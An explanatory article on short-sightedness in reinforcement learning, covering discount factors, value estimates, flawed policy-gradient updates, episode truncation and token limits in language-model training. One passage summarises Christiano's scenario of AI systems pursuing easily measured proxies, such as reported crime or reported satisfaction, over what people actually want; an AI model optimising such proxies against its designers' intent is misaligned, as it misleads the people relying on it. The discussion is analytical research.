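# Discounting, credit assignment and short-sightedness in reinforcement learning

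## What is reinforcement learning, and what would make a trained system short-sighted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens. The program tries actions without being told which are right, and training adjusts it so that actions with good results become more common. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples that a person has labelled with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, consider trial-and-error search and delayed reward the two most distinctive features of reinforcement learning. An action can change the next situation as well as the next reward, and through that situation, every reward that follows.

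Many of the early problems in reinforcement learning came from games, robots and industrial control. The method has since spread to language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, covers the classical algorithms, chatbots that learn from human feedback, and reasoning models. It describes balancing short-term and long-term objectives as one of the field's constant questions.

Reinforcement learning is in theory about the long run, but in practice several of its ordinary features make near rewards count for more than distant ones. Designers often give a reward less weight the longer it is delayed, and they stop attempts before all the consequences have appeared. Noise also builds up as the horizon lengthens, and it is hard to trace a late result to an early action.

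### A tutor with two choices

Suppose a program tutors a pupil in fractions. Each session has three exercises, followed by a quiz during which the program isn't allowed to help. At each exercise, the program has two possible actions: show the answer, or give a hint and make the pupil work.

Suppose that each correct exercise earns one point. Showing the answer produces a correct exercise every time. Making the pupil work produces one within the time limit only half of the time, so it earns half a point on average. The quiz pays one point on average to a pupil who worked through none of the exercises, and one more for each exercise that the pupil did work through. (These numbers are invented, but the conflict in them is familiar to anyone who has taught.)

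The *policy* is the rule by which the program picks an action in each situation, nowadays usually a neural network. "Always show the answer" is a policy; so is "toss a coin". One complete session, from the first exercise to the end of the quiz, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow an action:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step of the episode. Always showing the answer gives an average return of 3 + 1 = 4. Always making the pupil work gives 1.5 + 4 = 5.5. The program that looks worse at every single exercise does better over the session.

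What a system learns depends on what its designers choose to reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. The tutor's exercise points carry the same risk, because a correct exercise is supposed to be a step towards understanding, but the program can produce one without any understanding.

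A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. Suppose the tutoring program will make the pupil work on the second and third exercises. If the pupil also worked on the first, the return still to come is 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 5. If the program showed the first answer, it is 4. Showing the answer therefore brings a total of 1 + 4 = 5 points, while making the pupil work brings 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. A program that compares only the immediate points will wrongly show the answer. It can choose correctly if it adds the value of the next situation to each action's immediate points.

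Sutton and Barto give a similar example of how reward and value can differ. A program moves at random over a grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives 10 points but sends the program to a spot near the edge, so the square's value is 8.8, less than its reward. Another square gives 5 points and leads somewhere better, so its value is 5.3. Rewards come directly from the environment, but a program has to estimate values repeatedly from experience. That makes values much harder to get right, and in most methods any foresight the program has comes from those estimates.

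### Two ways of learning

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The program runs many sessions, choosing its actions partly at random, and training then changes the network so that the actions it took become more likely if the return was good, which usually means above average, and less likely if it was poor. For example, a tutor that tosses a coin at each exercise to decide whether to show the answer gets an average return of 4.75. If in one session it makes the pupil work through the first two exercises, shows the answer to the third, and gets a return of 6, the simplest version of the method makes all three choices more likely, even though showing the third answer lowers the pupil's quiz score by a point on average. Training corrects this mistake only over many sessions, because the tutor shows the answer more often in the weak sessions than in the strong ones.

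Temporal-difference learning works on the value function. It corrects each estimate towards the next one, without waiting for the episode to end. Sutton and Barto explain it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a drive of 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the commuter is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A method that learns only from final outcomes has to wait until the car is in the garage before it corrects the first estimate. A temporal-difference method moves that estimate from 30 towards 50 at once. In symbols, the update is

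V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here V(S) is the estimate for the current situation, R is the reward just received, and V(S′) is the estimate for the next situation. The step size α sets how far the correction goes, and γ is the discount factor, which the tutor can leave at 1 for now.

Suppose the tutor's estimate for the start of a session is 4. The pupil runs out of time on the first exercise, so the reward is 0, but the estimate for the new situation is 5. With a step size of one half, the update moves the starting estimate halfway from 4 to 5, to 4.5. The estimate rises even though the exercise earned no reward and the pupil has not yet taken the quiz.

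*Bootstrapping* means using an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed. Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess". For a fixed policy with values stored in a table, the estimates provably converge on the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. No one has proved that bootstrapping learns faster than waiting for the outcome, though in practice it usually has on tasks that involve chance.

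The one-step version does learn slowly from a late reward. If all the tutor's estimates start at zero and only the quiz gives a reward, the first session changes only the estimate for the situation just before the quiz. The next session can also change the estimate for the situation one exercise earlier, and so on. With three exercises this delay is minor, but with thousands of steps between an action and its result, the delay and the accumulated errors become a serious problem.

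Many systems combine the two methods. In an actor–critic design, the policy (the actor) chooses actions and a value function (the critic) assesses each one, so the policy gets feedback at every step even when the real reward comes late. This feedback reflects later rewards only as well as the critic's estimates do. If those estimates leave out the benefit that hard work brings in the later quiz, the critic will steer the tutor towards showing answers.

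### Three things that "myopic" can mean

People who call a trained system myopic, or short-sighted, may mean any of three faults, and people arguing about one tend to end up making claims about another.

In the textbook sense, an *objective* is myopic if the quantity that training aims to maximise gives little or no weight to later rewards. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Sutton and Barto call a learner with γ = 0 "myopic" because only the next reward counts. With γ = 0, the tutor compares one point with half a point and shows the answer.

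A *learning signal* is myopic if the information collected in training is not enough to detect a later effect, however much weight the objective would give that effect. The effect may occur after the session has ended, or it may occur during the session but be so obscured by other influences that no practical number of sessions would be enough to detect it.

*Behaviour* is myopic if the trained policy picks actions as though the future did not matter, however it came to do so.

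The faults often occur together, but any one of them can occur alone. For example, only the objective is short-sighted if γ stays at 0 but the exercise point is awarded only for answers that the pupil reaches without being shown. Showing now earns nothing and making the pupil work earns half a point, so the tutor makes the pupil work, and the quiz scores rise. The objective still gives the quiz no weight, but a well-chosen immediate reward leads the tutor to act as if it did. Every session's record includes a quiz score, so the designers could make those scores count by raising γ, without any new measurements. Sutton and Barto mention a simpler case, in which a myopic learner loses nothing because its actions affect only the next reward.

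The learning signal can be myopic on its own. Suppose γ is 1 and the designers write the mark from a June exam into the objective, but every session ends the same afternoon, there is no quiz, and the exam mark never reaches the training run. If there is also no time limit, each exercise earns its point whichever action the program takes, so training favours neither showing answers nor making pupils work. A policy that began as an imitation of good human teachers, who make their pupils work, will probably go on making pupils work. This behaviour suits the June exam, although training never checked that it did. The foresight is fragile, because if the time limit returns, training will wear the habit away through the extra half-point for showing answers, and no other reward will counteract it.

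Myopic behaviour can also appear when the training looks faultless. Suppose γ is 1, the quiz is back inside each session, and training runs for many thousands of sessions, but every pupil in training has already mastered fractions. Working through the exercises doesn't raise these pupils' quiz scores, so the best policy is to show them the answers, and training finds it. If a school then uses the program with beginners, the program still shows the answers, which did no harm in training, and the beginners fail the quiz. The objective gave the quiz its full weight, and the training signal would have revealed an effect of the exercises on quiz scores if the pupils in training had shown one.

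The remedies differ. Fixing a myopic objective may only require changing a number in the code. Fixing a myopic signal requires longer episodes, more data or better estimates, any of which can require substantial resources. Myopic behaviour of the last kind requires more varied training. These cases also show that a description of the training set-up cannot settle how a system will behave. A policy trained with a short horizon can still serve the long run, and a long horizon does not guarantee that it will, so someone has to test the policy itself.

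### An engineering limit or a lasting bias

If trained systems do tend to neglect the long run, the reason may be that the tools are still immature. Designers discount heavily because value estimates become unstable when they don't, and they cut episodes short because computing time costs money. On this reading, short-sightedness is an engineering limit, like a small memory or a slow processor, and better methods will remove it. The June exam looks like such a problem. A designer could wait for the marks, match them to the sessions and train on the result, or could find an early test that predicts the exam well.

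The other reading starts from goods much further in the future. The designers might really want the pupil to be able to judge a mortgage offer at age thirty. One episode would then take about twenty years. By the time the reward arrived, the program would be long obsolete and thousands of other influences would have affected the pupil. A better algorithm cannot shorten that wait. If most of what people care about in the long run is like the mortgage, training will keep underweighting long-run goods in favour of early ones, however good the methods become.

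Evidence that horizons are lengthening would show that the reach of training is growing, but it would not by itself decide between these readings. The engineering reading is right only if the relative gap between performance on near and far goals closes. Each improvement may help with near goals as much as with far ones, or more, in which case the gap would persist or widen even as systems get better at both.

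The answer matters more as people hand over more decisions to such systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. Such goals already have an advantage, and he expects machine learning to widen it by searching through far more strategies than people could try. For example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work, but there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. "Easily" and "soon" are separate conditions, though. A company's profit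 over ten years is simple to measure but distant, while a pupil's current understanding is hard to measure. Christiano allows that systems may pursue easily measured objectives over longer timescales, so longer horizons alone would not resolve his worry. His essay describes a scenario and reports no experiments, and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disputes that systems trained on quick feedback would carry a bias towards measurable goals into slower tasks. In the comments beneath the essay, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

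## How much does a discount factor cut the weight of later rewards?

With a discount factor γ below 1, training tries to make the *discounted return* large:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

In the tutoring example, giving a hint instead of the answer loses half a point on the exercise but adds one point to the quiz. The quiz is three steps away at the first exercise, two at the second and one at the third. A hint on the first exercise is therefore worthwhile only if γ³ is more than one half, which requires a γ above 0.79. If the designers set γ to 0.75, the best policy shows the answer to the first exercise (0.75³ is 0.42) but gives hints on the other two (0.75² is 0.56).

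A program that earns one point at every step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100, the same as 100 steps would earn without discounting, so the *effective horizon* is 100 steps. The *half-life* is the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2 / (−ln γ), or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Half-life at one step a second | Half-life at one step a day | Weight after 1,000 steps |
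|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 seconds | 6.6 days | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 69 seconds | 69 days | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 11.5 minutes | 1.9 years | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 1.9 hours | 19 years | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps contain 99% of the weight.

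Converting these figures to hours or years requires knowing how long each step lasts. At one step a second, a day has 86,400 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives a reward one day away a weight of about 10⁻³⁷⁷, which a computer's standard 64-bit number format would store as zero. To keep half the weight after a year at the same pace, designers would need a γ of about 1 − 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.999999978. At one step a day, an ordinary γ of 0.999 keeps half the weight for almost two years. Designers can therefore lengthen the horizon in real time without changing γ by having the program act less often.

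### A gain now and a cost for ever

Suppose action A pays 10 points now but costs 1 point at every step from step 50 onwards, for ever. Action B pays nothing and costs nothing. Without discounting, A is a terrible choice, because its cost grows without limit. With discounting, the cost is

γ⁵⁰ + γ⁵¹ + γ⁵² + … = γ⁵⁰ (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ⁵⁰/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.95, the discounted penalties total 0.077/0.05, or about 1.5 points, so A is worth 8.5 points and the best policy takes it. At γ = 0.99, they total 0.605/0.01, or 60.5 points, so A is worth −50.5 and the best policy refuses it. The best choice changes near γ = 0.974. The effective horizon there is 38 steps, which is shorter than the delay before the first penalty, but there are so many penalties that together they outweigh the gain.

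A program with γ = 0.95 may predict every one of these costs correctly and still choose A. Better predictions would not change the choice, because the fault is in the objective. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) isolated this effect in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* by simulating an agent that already knew its environment. At any step, the agent could take 4 points or pass them up for six steps and collect 1,000. Over 200 steps, it earned 792 points with γ at 0.4 or below and 33,000 with γ at 0.6 or above.

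In the choice between A and B, B remains better for every γ from about 0.974 up to 1. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every γ above some value below 1. Every finite problem (one with a limited number of situations and actions) has such a policy because there are only finitely many fixed policies to compare. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of γ therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy, and the last segment runs up to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite problem also has a threshold above which *any* policy that is best under the discounted objective is Blackwell optimal. Anyone who knew the threshold could solve the long-run problem with ordinary discounted methods.

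Discounting therefore need not cause short-sighted behaviour. With γ at 0.98, the cost at step 1,000 has a weight of about two billionths, yet the best policy still avoids A because the costs soon after step 50 are enough to rule it out. A heavily discounted objective leads to the wrong choice only when the late consequences would change the choice and the earlier ones do not already favour the same option.

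*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a collection of tasks, in which language models reason through problems of limited length. Each problem has its own threshold below 1 for the discount factor, so the highest threshold works for every problem in a finite set.

The threshold depends on the problem. If A's costs began at step 500, the threshold would be about γ = 0.9943, and if they began at step 5,000, about 0.9991. With γ = 0.99, the program would accept A whenever the costs begin at step 230 or later. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, states the general rule that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. This is compatible with Blackwell optimality because each finite problem has a high enough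 γ below 1, even though no single value is high enough for every problem.

The right value for a given problem is also hard to find. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which designers usually don't know beforehand. They can't set γ extremely close to 1 to be safe, because most algorithms become unstable there. Mathematicians are still working out how high the threshold can be. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the analysis from single decision-makers to two-player games.

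Raising γ can make a program's choice worse before it makes it better. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork at which the left branch pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the program takes the left branch only because the gain of 50 is too far off to matter. Above it, the program takes the left branch because the loss offsets the gain. Within the range, it takes the right branch because the gain still has enough weight to attract it and the later loss has too little to deter it.

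### Is the discount a preference or a setting?

A discount can reflect a real preference. An investor may value money next year less than money now, which can earn interest in the meantime. In reinforcement learning, γ is more often a setting of the algorithm, like the step size. The designers want a high total score, but they lower γ because this makes training work better, in part by reducing the noise from distant rewards.

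In an example of the second use, Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid and judged them by the undiscounted total. Of ten values of γ between 0.5 and 1, the best was about 0.94 when the items were close together and 0.97 when they were spread out. Agents that discounted therefore did better than an undiscounted agent on the undiscounted measure. Longer horizons worked better in other tasks. In one with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, an effective horizon of 128 steps did best.

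A program that takes action A at γ = 0.95 is doing what its designers asked if they chose γ to reflect how much they value later rewards. If they chose γ only to make training easier, taking action A is an error that they accepted, perhaps unknowingly.

Discounting can also be correct for someone who has no preference for early rewards, if the task may end at any moment. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each step that the pupil closes the tutoring program for good. The program then has a 0.99ⁿ chance of reaching a reward n steps away, so the expected total reward is exactly the discounted return with γ = 0.99. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write this as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard, the rate at which the task ends. This justifies discounting only at the rate of the real hazard. At one step a second, γ = 0.99 implies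 a 50% chance that the task will end within 69 seconds, which would be unrealistic for a program that manages a warehouse.

Fedus and colleagues also consider what happens when the hazard is constant but unknown. Each possible hazard gives its own exponential curve, and the right weight is the average of those curves. At long delays the average comes almost entirely from the low hazards, so it falls more slowly than a single exponential. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average after a delay t is

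1/(1 + kt)

which is known as *hyperbolic* discounting. The difference is enormous at long range. With a known hazard of 0.01 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 1/22,000. With an unknown hazard that averages 0.01, its weight is 1/11. Certainty about the hazard is a strong assumption, and the usual choice of a single γ carries it along.

Psychologists have found that people and many animals discount in roughly this hyperbolic way. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. An exponential discounter can't switch like this, because it always compares 1 with 1.1γ, however far off the two dates are.

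An agent whose preferences switch may abandon its plan when the time comes to carry it out. A *time-consistent* agent sticks to its earlier plans unless it learns something new. In one of the eleven hyperbolic settings that Lamont and colleagues simulated, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start towards the 1,000 at the next step. It did this 200 times and never started. Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent scheme in which a reward's weight depends solely on its delay from the present, as Fedus and colleagues note, citing a 1955 proof by the economist Robert Strotz. Time consistency is a good reason for its popularity, besides its mathematical convenience.

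An agent that is uncertain about the hazard can still be consistent. An agent that has survived for a year has evidence that the hazard is low, and if it updates its estimate, its later choices will match its original plan. The inconsistency comes from restarting the same curve at each step. Hutter describes another way to avoid it, by attaching the weights to dates instead of delays. If the reward at step k always has a weight of 1/k², the agent is consistent and its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. He remarks that people of age k don't usually seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

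Fedus and colleagues trained one network to estimate values for many γ at once, then combined the estimates to produce an agent that discounts hyperbolically. To their surprise, learning several horizons together often improved a strong game-playing agent even when it did not discount hyperbolically.

### Averages in place of discounts

For tasks that never end, the sum of undiscounted rewards can be infinite, which is one reason designers discount. Naik and colleagues propose maximising the *average reward* per step instead, which doesn't require choosing a γ. In the example above, A averages −1 per step in the long run and B averages 0, so B is better by this measure.

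One argument against discounting concerns neural networks and other compact representations, which can't express every possible policy. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every situation. In a small problem such a policy always exists. Among the policies that a limited network can express, however, one may do better in some situations and another in others, so that none is optimal by this definition. The designers then need a single score to compare policies, and they have to decide how much each situation counts towards it. If they weight situations by how often the policy encounters them, the score equals the average reward divided by (1−γ), so maximising it is the same as maximising average reward, whatever the value of γ.

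The choice of γ still matters because common algorithms do not maximise that score. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate in the current situation. With methods like that, γ changes which policy ranks highest, as it does with A and B, so a designer who treats γ as a mere setting may still be imposing a preference.

Average reward gives no weight to anything temporary, however large. If A's costs stopped at step one million, A and B would both average zero in the long run and so would score the same. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a reward only once, at any step k. The reward is (k−1)/k, so it grows slightly with each step the agent waits. If the agent has a fixed lifespan, it should wait until the last step. If it lives for ever and cares only about the total, it should always wait one more step,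 so it never collects anything. Hutter summarises this as "Immortal agents are lazy". Some discounting is useful when there is no deadline, because with γ = 0.99 the same agent would collect its reward after about ten steps.

### What policy-gradient code really optimises

The discounted return, as described so far, is a well-defined objective, whether or not it is a good one, but much of the code that is supposed to maximize it does something else.

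Policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. When the objective is discounted, γ appears in the gradient in two places. It discounts the rewards that follow each action, according to their distance from that action. It also multiplies the whole adjustment for an action at step t by γᵗ, because the objective discounts rewards from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.99, this outer factor gives an action at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of an action at the start. Most code drops the outer γᵗ and keeps the inner discount, because designers rarely want a program that hardly learns how to behave late in an episode.

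Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular actor–critic algorithms did not correctly estimate the gradient they were meant to follow, and argued that their bias made them better suited to average reward. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. If it were, then for any two parameters, changing the second would affect the update to the first exactly as much as changing the first affects the update to the second. In their two-choice example, these effects differ by a factor of γ.

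In principle, the shortened update can lead to a bad policy. Nota and Thomas describe a task with two choices, where the program has to use the same rule for both. Choosing "a" first earns 1 point, and choosing "b" loses 1. At the second choice, "a" costs 2 points and then brings 100, while "b" gains 2 points and then costs 100. With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so "a" scores higher. Always choosing "a" also gives the higher undiscounted total, 99 points to −99. But the shortened update gives the immediate reward of the second choice as much weight as that of the first. The 4-point advantage of "b" at the second choice outweighs the 2-point advantage of "a" at the first, so training drives the program towards always choosing "b", the worst policy by either measure. Similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 and above in long tasks.

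Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight omitted the outer factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned it. But the algorithms may not all follow the flawed update exactly. The proof covers the simplest version, and an October 2026 revision of the paper clarifies that the proof does not rule out proper gradients for the temporary objectives that methods such as PPO, a widely used algorithm, construct from each batch of data. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why these methods work well in practice.

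In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) suggest that the designers may be pursuing the undiscounted return and using γ to make the critic's estimates less noisy and easier for a network to represent. Nota (2022) supports that reading in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, which shows that the shortened update differs from the undiscounted gradient by at most an amount proportional to 1−γ. The error can still be large in a long task, because the constant of proportionality grows with episode length. Nota also proves that the method regains the usual guarantees for the undiscounted objective if the designers raise γ towards 1 as they shrink the step size, but the proof does not cover training with γ fixed at 0.99.

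## What does a learner miss when its episodes are cut off?

A γ of 1 gives every later reward its full weight, but training can count only the rewards that arrive before the episode stops. Designers often stop episodes early because some tasks, such as keeping a robot on its feet, have no natural end, and in others a half-trained program may wander in circles forever. Long episodes also use up computing time. Frequent restarts make the experience more varied too, because a robot that restarts on new ground every 20 seconds encounters more kinds of ground than one that spends an hour on the same slope.

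An episode *terminates* when the task itself ends, for example when a robot falls over. A trainer *truncates* an episode by stopping it while the task could go on. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line ends the task, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If the trainer only stops recording there, the policy should drive as though the race continued, going slower near the end to stay on the road.

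### A time-out mistaken for an ending

In temporal-difference learning, the target for each estimate is normally R + γV(S′). If the robot has just fallen, no more rewards can follow, so the target is R alone. If the episode reaches its time limit while the robot is still walking, the target should still be R + γV(S′). Much code has used R in both cases, which treats all rewards after the cut-off as zero.

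Suppose a robot earns one point per step and never falls, and γ is 0.99. The true value of its situation is 100. At a time-out, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the mistaken one is 1. In the code, the two differ by a single word. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for programmers, gives the wrong version as, in essence,

target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value

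where "done" equals 1 whenever an episode stops, for any reason. Replacing it with "terminated", which equals 1 only when the task has ended, corrects the error.

The mistake also affects value estimates far from the cut-off, because the robot usually can't observe how much time is left. The same situation sometimes gets a target that includes future reward and sometimes one that doesn't, and the value function settles on an average. If every step looks alike and episodes last 100 steps, one target in 100 leaves out future reward, and the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which is about 50. The time-outs act like a 1% chance of dying at each step and halve the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50, without any change to γ.

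Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that how designers should handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, the task really ends at the limit, and the program needs to be told how much time is left. In one of their examples, a program can wait and score nothing, or jump and gain one point but land in a trap where it loses a point at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. A program that isn't told the time remaining can't learn this, so the best it can do is never jump.

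If the limit exists only for the trainer's convenience, the program should learn as though the task went on. Pardo and colleagues therefore bootstrap at the cut-off, using the value function's estimate for the situation when time ran out. They first tested this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted a point and episodes lasted three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearer goal, even with too little time left to reach it. A learner that was given the time remaining stayed put when time was short. The bootstrapping learner always headed for the 50-point goal. It started each episode on a random square, so it could learn the values of squares near the goal in some episodes and use them to update the values of squares farther away in others.

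The results were more striking in simulated robotics tasks, which used PPO. A one-legged robot whose input included the time remaining learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, 50-step training episodes were usually just long enough to push a cube to one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the program trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

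The hopping policy lasted 5,000 times as long as any episode in its training, so training on short episodes does not always produce short-sighted behaviour. But hopping is repetitive. The robot's situation at step 100,000 is much like its situation at step 100, so the training episodes already contained nearly everything it would meet later.

Later studies of walking robots found the same error and similar gains from correcting it. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained several simulated bodies with a limit of 1,000 steps and a different algorithm. Bootstrapping helped most with the two bodies that reached the limit most readily. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and restarted each after 20 seconds. Bootstrapping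 raised the total reward by about 10 to 20% on flat and rough ground, though the robots could still learn to walk without it.

Rudin and colleagues also updated the policy after only about half a second of each robot's experience. Each episode continued across many updates, and the critic's estimate was used in place of all rewards after each half-second. Training worked less well when they made these stretches much shorter, so the critic's estimates could not entirely replace observed rewards.

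### How the error spread and how libraries fixed it

The mistake was common partly because the standard tools encouraged it. Gym, a library of practice tasks that most researchers used, reported the end of an episode with the single signal "done" and recorded the reason separately, where many programmers overlooked it. In July 2022, the developers who had taken over Gym checked the first four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Only one handled time-outs correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

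The developers then replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". They rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have gone on ignoring time-outs without their owners noticing. Gymnasium, Gym's successor, has always used the two signals.

Newer tools follow the same practice. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a library for fast parallel training that separates the two signals, and notes that recent versions of Gymnax, a similar library, do too. Jaxnasium also stores each episode's final observation, because the algorithm needs the value of that situation and an automatic restart would otherwise overwrite it. *rl-triton* (2026) adds a third case, for an episode still running when a batch of data ends. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping at time limits standard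 practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. This part of the problem has a known solution for robots and games, though individual programs can still get it wrong.

### Language models that run out of tokens

Training for language models has no such settled practice. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When it learns to solve problems, it often gets a single outcome reward for a correct final answer. If it reaches the token limit first, there is no final answer to check. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt. All the attempts failed alike, so training could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In a later version, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts ran over, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

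A limit that cuts off only some answers is harder to notice. *DAPO* (2025) points out that scoring those answers as failures penalises good reasoning that happened to be long. The model may learn to fit the limit as well as to solve the problems. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers ran past a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of training, and that share fell quickly as the model learned to write less. Shorter answers are an improvement if they are as good, but a method that needs 5,000 tokens gets no credit under that limit.

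Many designers instead *mask* the cut-off answers, which means leaving them out of the update. This made training more stable in *DAPO*, but later results conflict:

- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, which some 30% of answers exceeded at first. It helped less at 16,000 and hardly at all at 24,000.
- In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of answers ran past a similar 8,000-token limit at first, yet scoring them as failures worked well. The model used fewer tokens and could still improve in later stages.
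- *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that over-long attempts often come from a program stuck in a loop. Masking removes the penalty for looping, so the program may loop more.
- In *SWE-Master* (2026), also on software agents, training collapsed under a form of masking that had reportedly stabilised an earlier system.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masks only some of the cut-off answers when training coding models, which made training steadier than masking all or none of them. The conflict makes sense if cut-off answers are a mixture of promising work and aimless repetition. A failing score penalizes both, while masking excludes both from training, so the better choice depends on the mixture.

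Unlike either of these approaches, *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, estimates how an unfinished answer would have turned out. The model writes up to about 8,000 tokens at a time, and a value function scores the progress so far, so the policy can learn before the answer is complete. The model continues unfinished answers in the next round, up to a total of 24,000 tokens. The value function learns only from finished answers, so its estimates are based on actual results. On a test of competition mathematics, the method matched ordinary PPO in 60% less time.

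### Costs that no episode contains

Bootstrapping works only if the estimate at the cut-off is good. In the earlier example, action A gains 10 points now but loses 1 at every step from step 50 onwards, and action B does neither. At γ = 0.99, A is worth −50.5 points.

Now suppose that every training episode starts with this choice and stops after 40 steps, and that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. Each episode earns 10 points with A and 0 with B. No penalty appears in the data, so the learning signal is myopic whatever the value of γ in the objective, and even an undiscounted learner prefers A.

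The code can bootstrap correctly at step 40 and still get the wrong answer. After A, the true value at step 40 is −90.4, because the penalties begin ten steps later. Multiplied by 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.669, this lowers A's value from 10 to −50.5. But training episodes never continue past step 40, so if the value estimate there starts at zero, nothing corrects it, and A still appears to be worth 10. A neural network might produce an estimate other than zero by generalizing from situations that look similar, but no observation would support that estimate.

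Suppose instead that the designers start some of the 40-step episodes at step 30, after an earlier choice of A. Each of these episodes contains 20 penalties, so the value function can come to assign a low value to step 40 after A. Bootstrapping carries this low value back to the original choice, and the learner learns to refuse A even though no single episode contains both the choice and its penalties. This works only if step 40 looks different after A than after B. Otherwise, the value function gives the same estimate in both cases and A keeps its 10-point advantage.

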